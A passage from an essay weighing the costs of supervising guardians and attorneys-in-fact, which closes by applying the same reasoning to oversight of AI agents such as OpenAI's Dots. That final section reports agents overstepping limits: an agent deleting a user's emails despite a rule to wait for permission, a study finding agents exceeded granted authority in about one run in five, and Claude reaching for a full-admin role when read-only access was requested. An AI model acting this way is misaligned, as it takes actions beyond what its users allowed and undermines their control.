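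Whitton also wants evidence that a reform works before legislatures adopt it. She quotes a warning from two other lawyers, David English and Kimberly Wolff, that people will turn to riskier alternatives if powers of attorney become a nuisance. Walter might, for example, make Carol a joint owner of his bank account, and she could later argue that the money was hers. This risk is a good reason to keep any new duty light. Whitton's demand for evidence is harder to meet because private arrangements leave few records to study.

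The dispute is also about what Carol must do for Walter, apart from what she must report. Dessin (1996), in *Acting as Agent Under a Financial Durable Power of Attorney*, argued that the law had never properly defined the role. According to Boxx, Dessin proposed making an attorney-in-fact who has accepted the job liable if she fails to protect the principal's property after he loses capacity. Boxx agrees once the incapacity is clear, but worries about the years before that. A daughter who fears being sued may take over her father's chequebook too early, and he may then revoke her authority. Boxx would therefore apply the duty only to affairs that Carol has already taken on. If she had started paying the mortgage, for example, she couldn't then abandon the payments.

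Kohn (2006) proposes "elder empowerment" as a way to curb hidden abuses of powers of attorney. A duty to consult the principal would fit that approach. When Boxx wrote, California and Missouri already required an attorney-in-fact to keep in touch with the principal where possible. Missouri law also directed the attorney-in-fact to consult people who might know the principal's intentions if she couldn't communicate with him. If Carol had to discuss large payments with Walter from the start, he would hear about the repair bill while he could still walk outside and look at the work. She could lie to him, or skip the conversation and later claim it took place. But the duty would take little effort, and an honest daughter would learn what her father wanted while he could still tell her.

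## Weighing the cost of supervision against the losses it prevents

Asking Carol to discuss large payments with her father costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing even if it prevents very little theft. Court supervision costs thousands of dollars, so it has to prevent much more theft to be worthwhile. Calculating how much more takes only arithmetic, but some of the most important numbers are unknown.

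### What each arrangement costs

The table gives the five-year cost of each arrangement for Walter, with Carol serving unpaid in both. The bond premium and the yearly legal and court fees come from his worked account. The audit line assumes two full audits at $60 an hour, each lasting eight hours, the average in Minnesota. The other prices are assumptions for an uncontested case, and anyone facing this decision would do better to use local quotes.

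| Cost over five years | Guardianship | Power of attorney |
|---|---|---|
| Carol's lawyer for the petition | $4,000 | none |
| Walter's lawyer | $1,500 | none |
| Medical evaluation and filing fee | $1,000 | none |
| Drafting and notarising the document | none | $500 |
| Surety bond at $1,120 a year | $5,600 | none |
| Legal and court fees at $1,080 a year | $5,400 | none |
| Two audits by court staff | $960 | none |
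| **Total** | **$18,460** | **$500** |

Most of the $18,460 would come out of Walter's savings, though taxpayers may pay for the audits. Appointing a professional guardian instead of Carol, at an assumed $100 an hour for four hours a month, would add $24,000 in fees over five years and bring the total to more than a fifth of what Walter owns.

Only part of this money pays for supervision, because the $6,500 petition mainly gives Carol the authority to act. If Walter signed nothing while he was well, he can't avoid that expense, and the open question is how closely the court should check Carol afterwards. If he is still healthy at 72, he can avoid nearly the whole amount by signing a power of attorney.

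Guardianship also causes losses that aren't included in its fees. People under guardianship typically lose the right to vote or marry, according to GAO, and even under an order limited to money, Walter would have to ask his daughter for his own savings. One way to put a dollar value on this loss is to estimate what he would have paid at 72 to avoid it. If he would have paid $10,000, the gap between the two arrangements grows from about $18,000 to about $28,000.

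Delay and publicity are also drawbacks of court supervision. Bills may go unpaid while the family waits for a hearing, and the petition puts Walter's illness and finances into a court file that strangers may be able to read, depending on the state.

On the other hand, guardianship can protect Walter from people other than Carol. Under a power of attorney, he keeps the right to hire the roofer a third time. A guardian with control of his money can refuse to pay and may be able to cancel the contract. This protection has some value even if Carol is honest, but the calculations below leave it out because they cover only theft by the person in charge.

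### When supervision pays for itself

In money terms, supervision is worth having when:

fall in the chance of a loss × loss that nobody would recover > cost of supervision

Suppose Carol takes the $15,000 from the credit union in the first year, and every year takes $6,000 in cash and lets her husband overcharge by $2,000. Assume also that Walter never gets any of it back. After five years he has lost $55,000, which would have paid for nearly two and a half more years at home at the rate his savings were falling in the worked account.

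Guardianship costs $17,960 more than a power of attorney, or about 33 percent of the $55,000 loss from this theft. It is therefore worth the extra cost only if it lowers the chance of the theft by at least 33 percentage points, which is possible only if the chance without it is at least 33 percent. A father who thinks his daughter is that likely to steal from him shouldn't appoint her at all.

Guardianship looks worse with a more ordinary figure. Suppose one attorney-in-fact in ten would steal $55,000 over five years, which is probably a high estimate for a daughter Walter has known all her life. The average loss would then be $5,500. Even perfect supervision could save no more than that, which is less than a third of the extra cost of guardianship.

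Guardianship is easier to justify when more money is at stake. If the person in charge might take all $200,000, guardianship has to lower the chance of that by only 9 percentage points to be worth its cost. It could easily do so if that person is somebody Walter met last month.

The bond can be worth buying even if Walter would lose money on it on average, because he has only one set of savings. Over five years it costs $5,600, slightly more than the average loss of $5,500, even assuming the insurer repaid everything. People buy fire insurance on the same terms because they couldn't afford to replace the house. The sensible response is to make the protection cheaper. Blocking $170,000 of the savings, for instance, cuts the five-year premium to $1,350.

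### The same calculation with unread reports

Now suppose Walter never signed a power of attorney and the court has already appointed Carol as his guardian. The petition is paid for, so the court only has to decide whether to require yearly accounts and whether to read them. Carol prepares the accounts herself and pays $100 a year to file them. That fee and the chances of theft in the table are assumptions.

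| What the court does | Chance of theft over five years | Average loss | Cost of checking | Loss plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires no accounts | 10% | $5,500 | $0 | $5,500 |
| Requires accounts but never reads them | 9% | $4,950 | $500 | $5,450 |
| Requires accounts and audits two of them | 4% | $2,200 | $1,460 | $3,660 |

Filing accounts without an audit saves Walter $50 over five years. Auditing them costs another $960 and saves $2,750. Courts that collect accounts but don't read them therefore make families pay for filing without the audits that produce most of the savings.

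If the unread accounts also lead Walter's brother to stop asking questions, and the chance of theft rises to 12 percent, the loss and cost total $7,100, which is worse than requiring no accounts.

The table probably makes the audited version look worse than it should, because it assumes that a thief who faces an audit still steals for five years. If every theft ended after the first year, with $23,000 taken, the average loss would fall to $920.

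The result depends on Carol doing the accounts herself. If she needs a lawyer and pays the $1,080 a year shown in Walter's worked account, the total cost of the audited version is $8,560, which makes it worse than having no accounts. A form that an ordinary relative can complete may therefore help Walter as much as an extra auditor. Even so, once Carol has filed the accounts, two audits need to lower the chance of theft by only 1.7 percentage points to cover their cost.

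### Why the chance of being caught matters

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people decide whether to commit a crime much as they make other decisions, by weighing the gain against the punishment and the chance of being caught. This gives a rough idea of what it takes to deter Carol from withdrawing $6,000 a year in cash.

This calculation assumes that a guardian caught taking $6,000 must repay it and also faces a further penalty, such as a fine or legal fees. If the court reads one account in 20 closely enough to notice the missing money, she has a 95 percent chance of keeping it, for an average gain of $5,700. The further penalty would have to exceed $114,000 to outweigh that gain. If the court notices one time in three, a penalty of a little over $12,000 is enough.

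Becker's reasoning also suggests saving money by catching few offenders and punishing them very severely. This approach suits guardianship badly because many of the guardians in GAO's cases could not repay even what they had taken, let alone pay a large fine, and Minnesota's audits rarely ended in a conviction. Raising the chance of being caught is more practical.

A court can deter theft without auditing every guardian, because deterrence depends on how likely a guardian thinks an audit is. Telling every new guardian that the court audits accounts at random might deter some thefts before the first audit. But if a guardian submits four accounts and nobody asks her a question, she will think an audit is less likely.

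Some guardians don't calculate in this way. In 2019 the German police university and Leibniz University Hannover published a study of property offences by court-appointed guardians. According to a summary by BdB, an association of professional guardians, most of the offences involved no structured preparation and were more or less spontaneous responses to personal difficulties. An earlier study by Binninger of 38 Bavarian prosecution files is consistent with this. *Betreut und betrogen?*, a research review by Görgen, Meier and colleagues (2018), reports that the guardian was trying to avert a financial emergency in 18 of those files. The motive was personal enrichment in 12 and a feeling of being entitled to the money in three.

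Someone who is about to lose her house and tells herself she will put the money back may give little thought to a penalty, so a blocked bank account would stop her more reliably. Prompt checking would also limit the damage. In the 2019 study, the time between the first and last offence was 477 days, so in a typical case at least one yearly account should have fallen due before the thefts ended.

### Why recorded thefts can't show which arrangement is safer

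Recorded cases can't be used to compare how often guardians and attorneys-in-fact steal, even where the records are good, so the comparison has to rely on assumptions.

People under guardianship differ from people who sign powers of attorney even before any supervision begins. Someone who signs a power of attorney usually has a relative or friend they trust. A court is more likely to appoint a guardian for someone who has nobody, whose relatives are fighting, or whose attorney-in-fact has already stolen from them. Theft could therefore be more common under guardianship than under powers of attorney, even if supervision prevented much of it.

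Theft is also easier to detect under supervision. An auditor may report Carol if she takes $6,000 as guardian, but nobody might ever find out if she takes it as attorney-in-fact.

#### The Bavarian police records

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a German study, *Sicherheitspotenziale im höheren Lebensalter* (Görgen, Wagner and colleagues, 2014). It sampled Bavarian police records from 2009 to 2012 with victims aged 60 or over, identified 128 cases involving court-appointed guardians and 97 involving people who misused a private power of attorney, and used the sample to estimate yearly totals.

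German guardians work under rules much like Carol's. They file an inventory and yearly accounts, which a court officer checks, although courts can excuse close relatives from accounting. Nobody routinely checks people who hold private powers of attorney.

| Victims aged 60 or over | Court-appointed guardians | Holders of private powers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated recorded victims a year | 69 | 69 |
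| Recorded victims per 100,000 residents of that age | 2.21 | 2.19 |
| Median amount taken | €13,591 | €33,570 |
| Average amount taken | €37,143 | €69,232 |
| Suspect was a relative or lived with the victim | about 33% | 60% |

The matching totals don't mean that the arrangements are equally safe, because they are rates per resident rather than per guardianship or per power in use. Suppose 50,000 older Bavarians had guardians and 250,000 had someone using a private power. The police would then have recorded 1.4 victims for every 1,000 guardianships and 0.3 for every 1,000 powers, and the private arrangement would look five times safer.

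But suppose also that the police learn of 30 percent of thefts by guardians and only 5 percent of thefts under powers of attorney. The real number of victims a year would then be 230 under guardianships and 1,380 under powers of attorney, or 4.6 for every 1,000 guardianships and 5.5 for every 1,000 powers. The private arrangement would be slightly more dangerous. All of these rates rest on invented figures, and the police records fit both conclusions.

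The median theft under a private power of attorney was about two and a half times as large as under a guardianship. One plausible reason is that these thefts go on for longer because nobody checks an account. In a related group of cases, relatives and acquaintances had deceived the victim. In several of these, a relative had taken all of the victim's wealth, and other family members found out only after the victim died. But families may also report only the larger thefts to the police, and people who sign private powers may have more money to steal.

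The data have two further limitations. The cases are suspicions that the police recorded, and many never led to a conviction. In Binninger's files, prosecutors dropped the proceedings against 25 of 41 suspects. Many of the private powers also covered only a bank account, which makes them much narrower than the document Walter would sign. That is presumably why Görgen and colleagues could write in their 2018 review that Germany had no empirical findings on the misuse of broad powers signed in preparation for incapacity.

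#### Who notices a theft

The German research gives better evidence about detection. According to BdB's summary of the 2019 study, court officers who checked the guardian's papers uncovered 34.8 percent of the cases. Relatives uncovered 21.7 percent, guardians who took over from the suspect 13 percent, and the victims themselves 8.7 percent.

Nearly half of these cases came to light through a court officer or a replacement guardian. No court officer monitors a private power of attorney, and a replacement guardian is appointed only if somebody has already gone to court. Newly appointed guardians discovered some of the Bavarian thefts under private powers when they noticed that the person's money had been disappearing.

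The percentages come from a very small study. Members of the German parliament complained that the researchers had only 27 prosecution files, from two of the 16 states, in questions reproduced in the government's reply, Bundesregierung's *Schädigung der Vermögen von alten und pflegebedürftigen Menschen* (2019). A third of the cases is therefore fewer than ten. The files also can't show how many thefts the court officers missed.

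Detection seems to differ even among supervised guardians. Professionals appeared in the files somewhat more often than volunteers, many of whom are relatives. The researchers concluded that professionals were no more inclined to steal, but volunteers were less likely to be caught. This conclusion is plausible because German courts check professionals more closely, although BdB represents professionals and so has an interest in it.

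German criminal law may also hide family thefts. For breach of trust against a relative or someone in the same household, prosecutors need a formal complaint from the victim or the victim's legal representative. If Carol stole from Walter in Germany and he lacked the capacity to complain, somebody would first have to get a guardian appointed who was not involved in the theft. If Walter died before anyone complained, his brother could not complain for him, because the right to complain about a property offence does not pass to relatives. In one study in the 2018 review, prosecutors dropped eight of 29 cases solely because nobody had complained. The government defended the rule as a way for families to settle such matters privately. That may suit a quarrel between equals, but it works poorly when one relative has dementia.

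In a 2020 statement to a parliamentary committee, *Stellungnahme zum Antrag der Abgeordneten Aggelidis, Suding und weiterer*, Görgen wrote that people holding private powers of attorney face much less public control than guardians when they manage money. He thought it very likely that thefts within such relationships of trust stay hidden, and said that hardly anything was known about how many there are.

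#### England's register

In England and Wales, a public body called the Office of the Public Guardian deals with both arrangements. It registers "lasting" powers of attorney, the English equivalent of durable ones, and supervises "deputies", the equivalent of guardians. It reviews deputies' yearly reports but normally looks into an attorney-in-fact only when somebody raises a concern.

The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) lists 10,620,245 registered powers of attorney and 64,456 deputyships, or about 165 powers for every deputyship. People raised 13,183 concerns during the year, and the office accepted 3,645 for investigation. Even if all of these had been about powers of attorney, there would have been only one investigation for every 2,900 powers.

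This is a poor measure of safety. The register includes powers of attorney made by many people who are well and still manage their own money, as Walter did at 72. The office can investigate only if the person lacks capacity, and its oversight ends when the person dies, which is when relatives may first see the bank statements.

The published total of 3,645 investigations doesn't separate attorneys-in-fact from deputies. If both groups were investigated at the same rate, deputies would account for about 22 of them. A higher number would make deputies look worse, but it may partly reflect the fact that deputies must submit reports, which can bring problems to light.

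Investigators closed 2,982 investigations, of which 13 percent, or roughly 390, led to court action. Another 5 percent ended with a milder measure, such as asking for new accounts in a few months. The remaining 82 percent needed no further action, either because the investigation had solved the problem or because there was no evidence for the concern. In one of these cases, a care home had threatened to evict a resident over unpaid fees. Her attorneys-in-fact had taken nothing but were overwhelmed by the decision whether to sell her house, and the debt was paid once they had help.

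In England, Walter's brother could complain about a power of attorney to a public office that investigates such complaints as part of its ordinary work and can get records from the banks. Most of the United States has no such office. But the English investigations took 198 working days on average, against a target of 70. Carol could withdraw another $4,500 in cash in those nine months or so.

### Representative payees as a middle case

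The American representative payee falls between a guardian and an attorney-in-fact. A federal agency appoints the payee, so there is no petition to pay for. The payee controls only the person's benefits, not their savings, which limits the possible loss even when nobody is checking. If Walter received $1,500 a month and his payee stole all of it for six months, he would lose $9,000, but the payee could not reach his $200,000 in savings.

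Federal agencies have checked payees unevenly. When GAO looked in 2010, Social Security compared the names of proposed payees with lists of prisoners, fugitives and parole violators, but Veterans Affairs and the Office of Personnel Management did not. Social Security required most payees to complete a standard accounting form. Veterans Affairs asked for a two-page report and, if the payee was also a guardian, a copy of whatever the guardian had sent the court. The personnel office sent a short survey that guardians did not have to answer, and left the courts to monitor them. Guardians were the payees for 34 percent of the office's beneficiaries over 50 who had a payee, so the office was relying heavily on courts that might not have been reading the guardians' accounts.

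Social Security's yearly form for payees had much the same weakness as Carol's account. In 2007 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the federal government, concluded that the form did not collect the information needed to detect misuse. The committee recommended that Social Security look more closely at the kinds of payees most likely to misuse benefits.

Congress moved in that direction in 2018, when it excused many parents and spouses who live with the beneficiary from filing the form and funded disability rights organisations in the states to review payees. This replaced a weak check on nearly everyone with a stronger check on fewer people. On the figures used for Walter, the change is worthwhile because unverified paperwork prevents so little loss. But it leaves a dishonest spouse under even less scrutiny than before.

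### How far Walter's own choice should count

The calculations so far use a fixed chance of theft, but Walter can lower it by choosing a trustworthy agent, which can substitute for auditing and costs much less. If his knowledge of Carol means the chance is 2 percent instead of 10, the average loss falls to $1,100, and hardly any supervision that costs more than that would save enough to cover its cost.

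Supervision also applies mostly to honest families. If guardianship lowers the chance of theft from 10 percent to 4, it prevents six thefts per 100 families, and preventing each $55,000 theft costs about $300,000. Two audits that lower the chance from 9 percent to 4 cost $19,200 per theft prevented. The case against putting everyone under court supervision is therefore much stronger than the case against auditing guardians whom courts already supervise.

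Consent also matters. While he was well, Walter decided that he wanted his daughter, not a judge, to look after his money, and that his finances should stay private. When the German federal government consulted experts on reforming guardianship law, most advised restraint in regulating private powers of attorney further. Many people evidently value the choice, as the English office received almost 1.6 million applications to register powers in a single year.

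Walter makes the decision at 72 but bears the consequences at 81, when the 2 percent figure may be out of date. His consent for Carol to act for him does not cover theft. If he is wrong, he will have no working years left to earn the money back.

Respect for his choice is a good reason not to impose a full guardianship on him, but a weaker reason to reject a light check that he could have declined when he signed. A yearly account to his brother might take Carol three hours to prepare and the brother two to review. At $30 an hour, that time would cost $750 over five years, and the account would be worth the cost if it lowered the chance of theft by 1.4 percentage points. For a healthy man with a relative he trusts and another who will read bank statements, a power of attorney with such an account is the better choice.

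### Matching the check to the risk

An eight-hour audit costs about the same whether the person owns $5,000 or $2 million. Two such audits would use up 19 percent of the smaller estate and 0.05 percent of the larger one. It makes sense to supervise more closely as the sum at risk rises, as Minnesota already does with its threshold for full audits. In England, the Office of the Public Guardian charges deputies a yearly fee that depends on how much supervision the case needs.

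BdB would go further for wealthy people and have courts appoint a second guardian to check the first whenever the assets exceed an unspecified amount. It also supports the 2019 study's recommendation that two people draw up the inventory together, at least when the assets are substantial, and adds that two people should be present when a guardian first enters the home or opens a safe deposit box.

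The joint inventory looks like particularly good value. German practitioners interviewed by Görgen and colleagues saw the largely unchecked inventory as an important opportunity for crime, and Carol used hers to hide the credit union account. A witness who spends three hours going through Walter's papers at $60 an hour costs $180. The review covers that cost if it lowers the chance of losing the $15,000 by 1.2 percentage points. The witness might miss the account, but a second person opening the post has a fair chance of finding a credit union statement.

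A court could combine the cheaper measures for Walter. Over five years, blocking $170,000 and bonding the rest would cost $1,350, the witness $180 and the two audits $960, for a total of $2,490. A bond on the full amount and the same two audits would cost $6,560. The cheaper package covers its cost if it lowers the chance of Carol's thefts by 4.5 percentage points, which seems achievable if the initial chance was 10 percent. If it was 2 percent, the package would cost more than it saves, and the court should probably keep only the witness and the first audit.

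Setting the level of supervision by the sum at risk has some weaknesses. The sum comes from the guardian's own inventory, so a guardian who hides an account may also qualify for lighter checks. This is another reason to spend money on the inventory first. A theft that a court would consider minor can also take everything from someone who has $8,000 and no other savings. Courts should compare the year-end balance with a bank statement in every guardianship, since this takes only a few minutes.

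Exempting relatives from supervision would be a mistake. In the Bavarian records, the median theft by guardians who were relatives or already knew the person was €18,373, compared with €12,400 for the others. The first group had only 38 cases, so the gap may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that family guardians need less checking. A guardian's finances are probably a better guide to who needs checking, because many of Binninger's suspects were in financial trouble.

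Extending random audits to powers of attorney is harder. Auditing 2 percent of them each year at $480 apiece would average only $9.60 per power, but in England it would mean more than 212,000 audits a year. The office that would have to do them accepted 3,645 investigations and took an average of 198 working days to finish each one. An office could limit the audits to powers already in use, but it would first have to find out which ones are. Even then, at 2 percent a year, an attorney-in-fact would have only about a 10 percent chance of being audited in five years.

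A public office with so few investigators would do better to focus on people who have nobody else looking out for them. In one of the Bavarian cases, a stranger won a widower's trust at his wife's funeral and obtained power of attorney. The police thought the stranger had probably picked him because the death notice named no other relatives. Someone like the widower, with $40,000 and no visitors, needs an auditor more than Walter, who has $200,000 and a brother who reads the bank statements.

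## Deciding how much oversight an AI agent needs

An AI agent is a program that can take actions as well as write text, such as searching someone's email, filling in a web form or buying something. A user who connects an agent to their accounts is delegating to it, much as Walter delegated to Carol, and no judge has to approve the arrangement. The company that makes the agent runs some checks, but normally nobody else looks at how it handles a particular user's affairs unless the user asks.

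The comparison is only about supervision. Software isn't a legal person, so it can't hold a power of attorney, owe Walter a duty or pay him damages.

### What Dots may do alone

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, keep working after the user closes the app. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers to its more expensive Pro plan. It opened them to the $20-a-month plan on December 2, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Meta offers a similar agent, Muse, for free, according to KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT’s Dots Reach Plus and the UK*.

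In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user decides which accounts to connect. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes further settings that determine when the software may read a connected account and when it may act on it.

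Dots buy things through a payment feature called Wallet, which is now also available to US subscribers on the cheaper plan (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never sees the card number, and every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and total, selects a card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). For other sensitive steps, such as moving money or changing a password, the agent hands control back to the user.

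Users can write standing rules for a Dot, such as "always ask before sending an email". OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before the agent acts. An activity view lists what the agent has done and what it plans to do next. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the user can pause the agent at any time, delete it or disconnect an account.

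On paper, this is much tighter control than Walter had over Carol, who could move his savings without asking him. It is also close to what OpenAI allowed in 2025, when a spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company had trained its earlier agent to ask before buying anything and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking. But OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, and most of these controls work only if the user pays attention.

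### Four questions, in order

#### Can the user judge the work?

Anyone can see whether the right groceries arrived, but judging whether an agent chose a good savings account is much harder. Even experts may defer to an agent on questions within their own field.

*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with the company's coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. With two equally good options and no influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50 percent. The analysts weren't necessarily making mistakes, because the questions had more than one reasonable answer, but their approval was weak evidence of an independent decision.

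If the user can't judge the work, asking for their approval won't help much. Someone who can judge it has to do the checking.

#### Can anyone undo the loss?

The sensible rule is to check an AI agent's reversible actions afterwards and its irreversible ones beforehand. If an agent buys the wrong coat, the shop may take it back, and a card company may refund a disputed charge, but nobody can recall an email that a stranger has already read.

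In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent would take about eight irreversible actions in every 1,000. The figure is only a rough guide for agents that manage household money, because nearly half of the actions were in software engineering and Anthropic used its own model to classify them.

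#### What does a check cost?

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a month and the user spends ten seconds approving each one. The approvals take 50 minutes a month, worth $25 at $30 an hour, which is more than the subscription costs. An automated check costs far less per action. As with Carol, a check is worth having if it prevents more loss than it costs.

#### Who reads the results?

A complete log of an agent's actions, like a guardian's accounting, protects nobody if no one reads it. It may even do harm if the user assumes that OpenAI is reading it. Before connecting an account, the user should decide who will read the log and when. That person should also have the bank statement, because an agent's record of its own payments, like a guardian's, needs to be checked against an outside source.

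### Do people read what they approve?

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before each action. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

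To find out how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while an automated check that sorts actions into safe and risky blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

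Anthropic was arguing for replacing permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to explain by indifference alone.

Human testers added very little to the software's automated check. The software let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them. Together they would have stopped 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the software alone.

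People pay more attention to larger questions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, though it doesn't measure how many dangers they caught, since some of them just wanted a different design. Anthropic doesn't make the comparison, but a court that asks Carol for a financial plan similarly assumes that a judge will think harder about one budget than about 150 receipts.

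Anthropic's autonomy study found that people also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for a programmer at the screen, but less reassuring for a user of Dots, who may be asleep while the agent works.

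#### When the agent ignores the rule

An approval rule fails if the agent doesn't follow it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her permission. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much bigger, and the rule about waiting seems to have dropped out of the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

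SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), which recounts the episode, also reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities. In 19.2 percent of cases across thousands of test runs, agents exceeded the authority users had given them. That rate depends on the tasks the researchers chose, so it can't be applied directly to ordinary errands. But it is high enough that nobody should rely on a written instruction to protect anything valuable.

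Yue's rule worked like an instruction to Carol in Walter's power of attorney not to make gifts. Carol could ignore the instruction, but a blocked account would stop her. For email, the equivalent of a blocked account is a permission that lets the AI agent read messages but not delete them.

### Three jobs for an agent

#### A grocery order

Suppose a user asks an agent to spend about $90 a week on groceries. The user can easily judge the result and can return or put up with most mistakes. Checking the basket takes a minute, worth 50 cents at $30 an hour. If one order in 20 contains a mistake that costs $10, the average loss is also 50 cents an order, so checking saves no more than it costs, even if the user spots every mistake.

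A spending limit of $120 per grocery order would be enough oversight for most households, although OpenAI currently requires approval for every purchase. Nobody needs to read the agent's log, because the user will see the food. But if someone in the house has a nut allergy, a refund can't undo the harm from a wrong ingredient, so somebody should check the items that might contain nuts every time.

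#### A year of paying bills

Suppose the agent pays 12 bills a month, or 144 a year. Dots hand control back to the user when money has to move, so for now the agent would prepare the payments and the user would make them. Letting the agent make the payments is an obvious next step for these products.

The user could judge any one of these bills but probably won't read all 144 carefully. That would take almost five hours at two minutes each, and the behavior of Claude Code's users suggests that the later bills would get less attention. It makes more sense to let the agent pay familiar companies amounts within a set range and ask about everything else. If ten bills a year are unusual, the user spends 20 minutes on them and is more likely to read each one.

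A changed bank account number should always count as unusual. A criminal can send a convincing invoice with new payment details, and the money may be gone before anyone notices. The user should confirm the change by calling the company on a number from an old bill.

This arrangement still misses bills the agent fails to pay. An agent that overlooks the house insurance sends no approval request, and if the policy lapses before a fire, the loss could be larger than the losses from all its other mistakes combined. The user therefore needs a list of expected bills and an alert when one hasn't been paid. Somebody should also compare the list with the bank statement once a month.

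#### The savings of someone losing capacity

Suppose Walter set up an AI agent at 75, and at 79 he is becoming confused and can no longer judge its work. He might approve any payment that appears on his phone, and a face scan can prove that he is holding the phone but not that he understands what he is paying for.

Like a durable power of attorney, the agent also continues to act after Walter loses capacity. It runs as long as someone pays the subscription, and Walter pays it through automatic billing.

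A person with legal authority has to take over. If that person is Carol, she must choose and supervise the agent with the ordinary care she owes her father. She could block $170,000 of his savings, as a court might, and each month move the $4,000 he typically spends into a separate account. If the agent can use only that account, it can lose at most about $4,000 in a month, rather than $200,000. The agent should have no power to make gifts or change who inherits an account. Carol should approve every new payee, and Walter's brother should get the statements directly from the bank.

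The agent might be more useful as a check on Carol than as her assistant. Minnesota's auditors need about eight hours for one set of accounts, but software could read Walter's bank transactions every day. It would probably flag Carol's first $500 cash withdrawal. It might also find that her husband owns the building firm, although it couldn't detect that the repair was worth only $1,500. It would need access to Walter's email, post or tax return to find the credit union account.

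The brother would have to control the settings, because Carol could otherwise disconnect the account she was stealing from. Somebody should test the software on past cases first, because it could be as unhelpful as Minnesota's automatic flags.

### What the court's tools become

This table pairs each step of court monitoring with a rough counterpart for AI agents. The companies don't compare their controls with guardianship, so the pairings are only an analogy.

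| Court tool | Counterpart for an AI agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Testing the model before release, then trying it on a low-risk account | The company may later change the model |
| Surety bond | Card dispute rights, insurance or a guarantee from the company | Dispute rights cover only eligible purchases |
| Blocked account | A spending limit, or a separate account with little money in it | Someone has to top it up |
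| Inventory | A list of connected accounts and what the agent may do in each | The list grows without anyone reviewing it |
| Annual accounting | The activity log, read alongside the bank statement | The user may never open it |
| Audit | An outside review of a random sample of actions | Strangers may see private information |
| Court visitor | Outside assessors who work inside the AI company | They don't examine one user's affairs |
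| Suspension or removal | Pausing the agent or disconnecting its accounts | This doesn't reverse what it has already done |

Test results go out of date faster for an agent than for a guardian. Carol changes over the years, but she remains the same person. A company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, as if the court had sent Walter a new guardian without a hearing. After a major update, the user should watch the agent closely again for a while, even if the old version worked well for a year.

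Permissions should also be as narrow as the job allows, because agents sometimes try to use more authority than they need. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control before the automated check stopped it. OpenAI advised users of its earlier agent to avoid open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything". The uniform act on powers of attorney similarly requires Walter to grant the most dangerous powers expressly.

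Suspension can also be incomplete. OpenAI notes that its app permissions don't change access in the connected service, so a user who wants to shut an agent out entirely may need to revoke its access there as well. California's fiduciary bureau had a similar problem when a court suspended Donna Bogdanovich's licence but she kept her appointments.

The closest counterpart to a court visitor is an outside assessor working inside an AI company, which is a recent arrangement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that would work within the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Assessors like these could find a weakness that affects every Dot, which no visitor to Walter's house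 could do, but they won't notice that one agent has been paying Walter's roofer twice.

### What agency law adds

Legal scholars have mostly compared AI agents with employees, brokers and other human agents rather than with guardians. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses the law and economics of agency to identify three problems: the agent may know more than the user, has discretion, and may not be loyal. He doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to settle who is liable for them.

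Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more optimistic in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They argue that the ways programs connect to one another can discipline agents, perhaps better than legal rules discipline people. They also argue that humans should remain responsible for what agents do, and that the law shouldn't treat agents as persons.

Wallet supports Desai and Riedl on one point, because an agent that never receives Walter's card number can't leak it, while a human assistant who knows the number can misuse it. Kolt's concern still applies to decisions that involve judgement, since a log can show that an agent bought a particular television without showing why the agent chose it.

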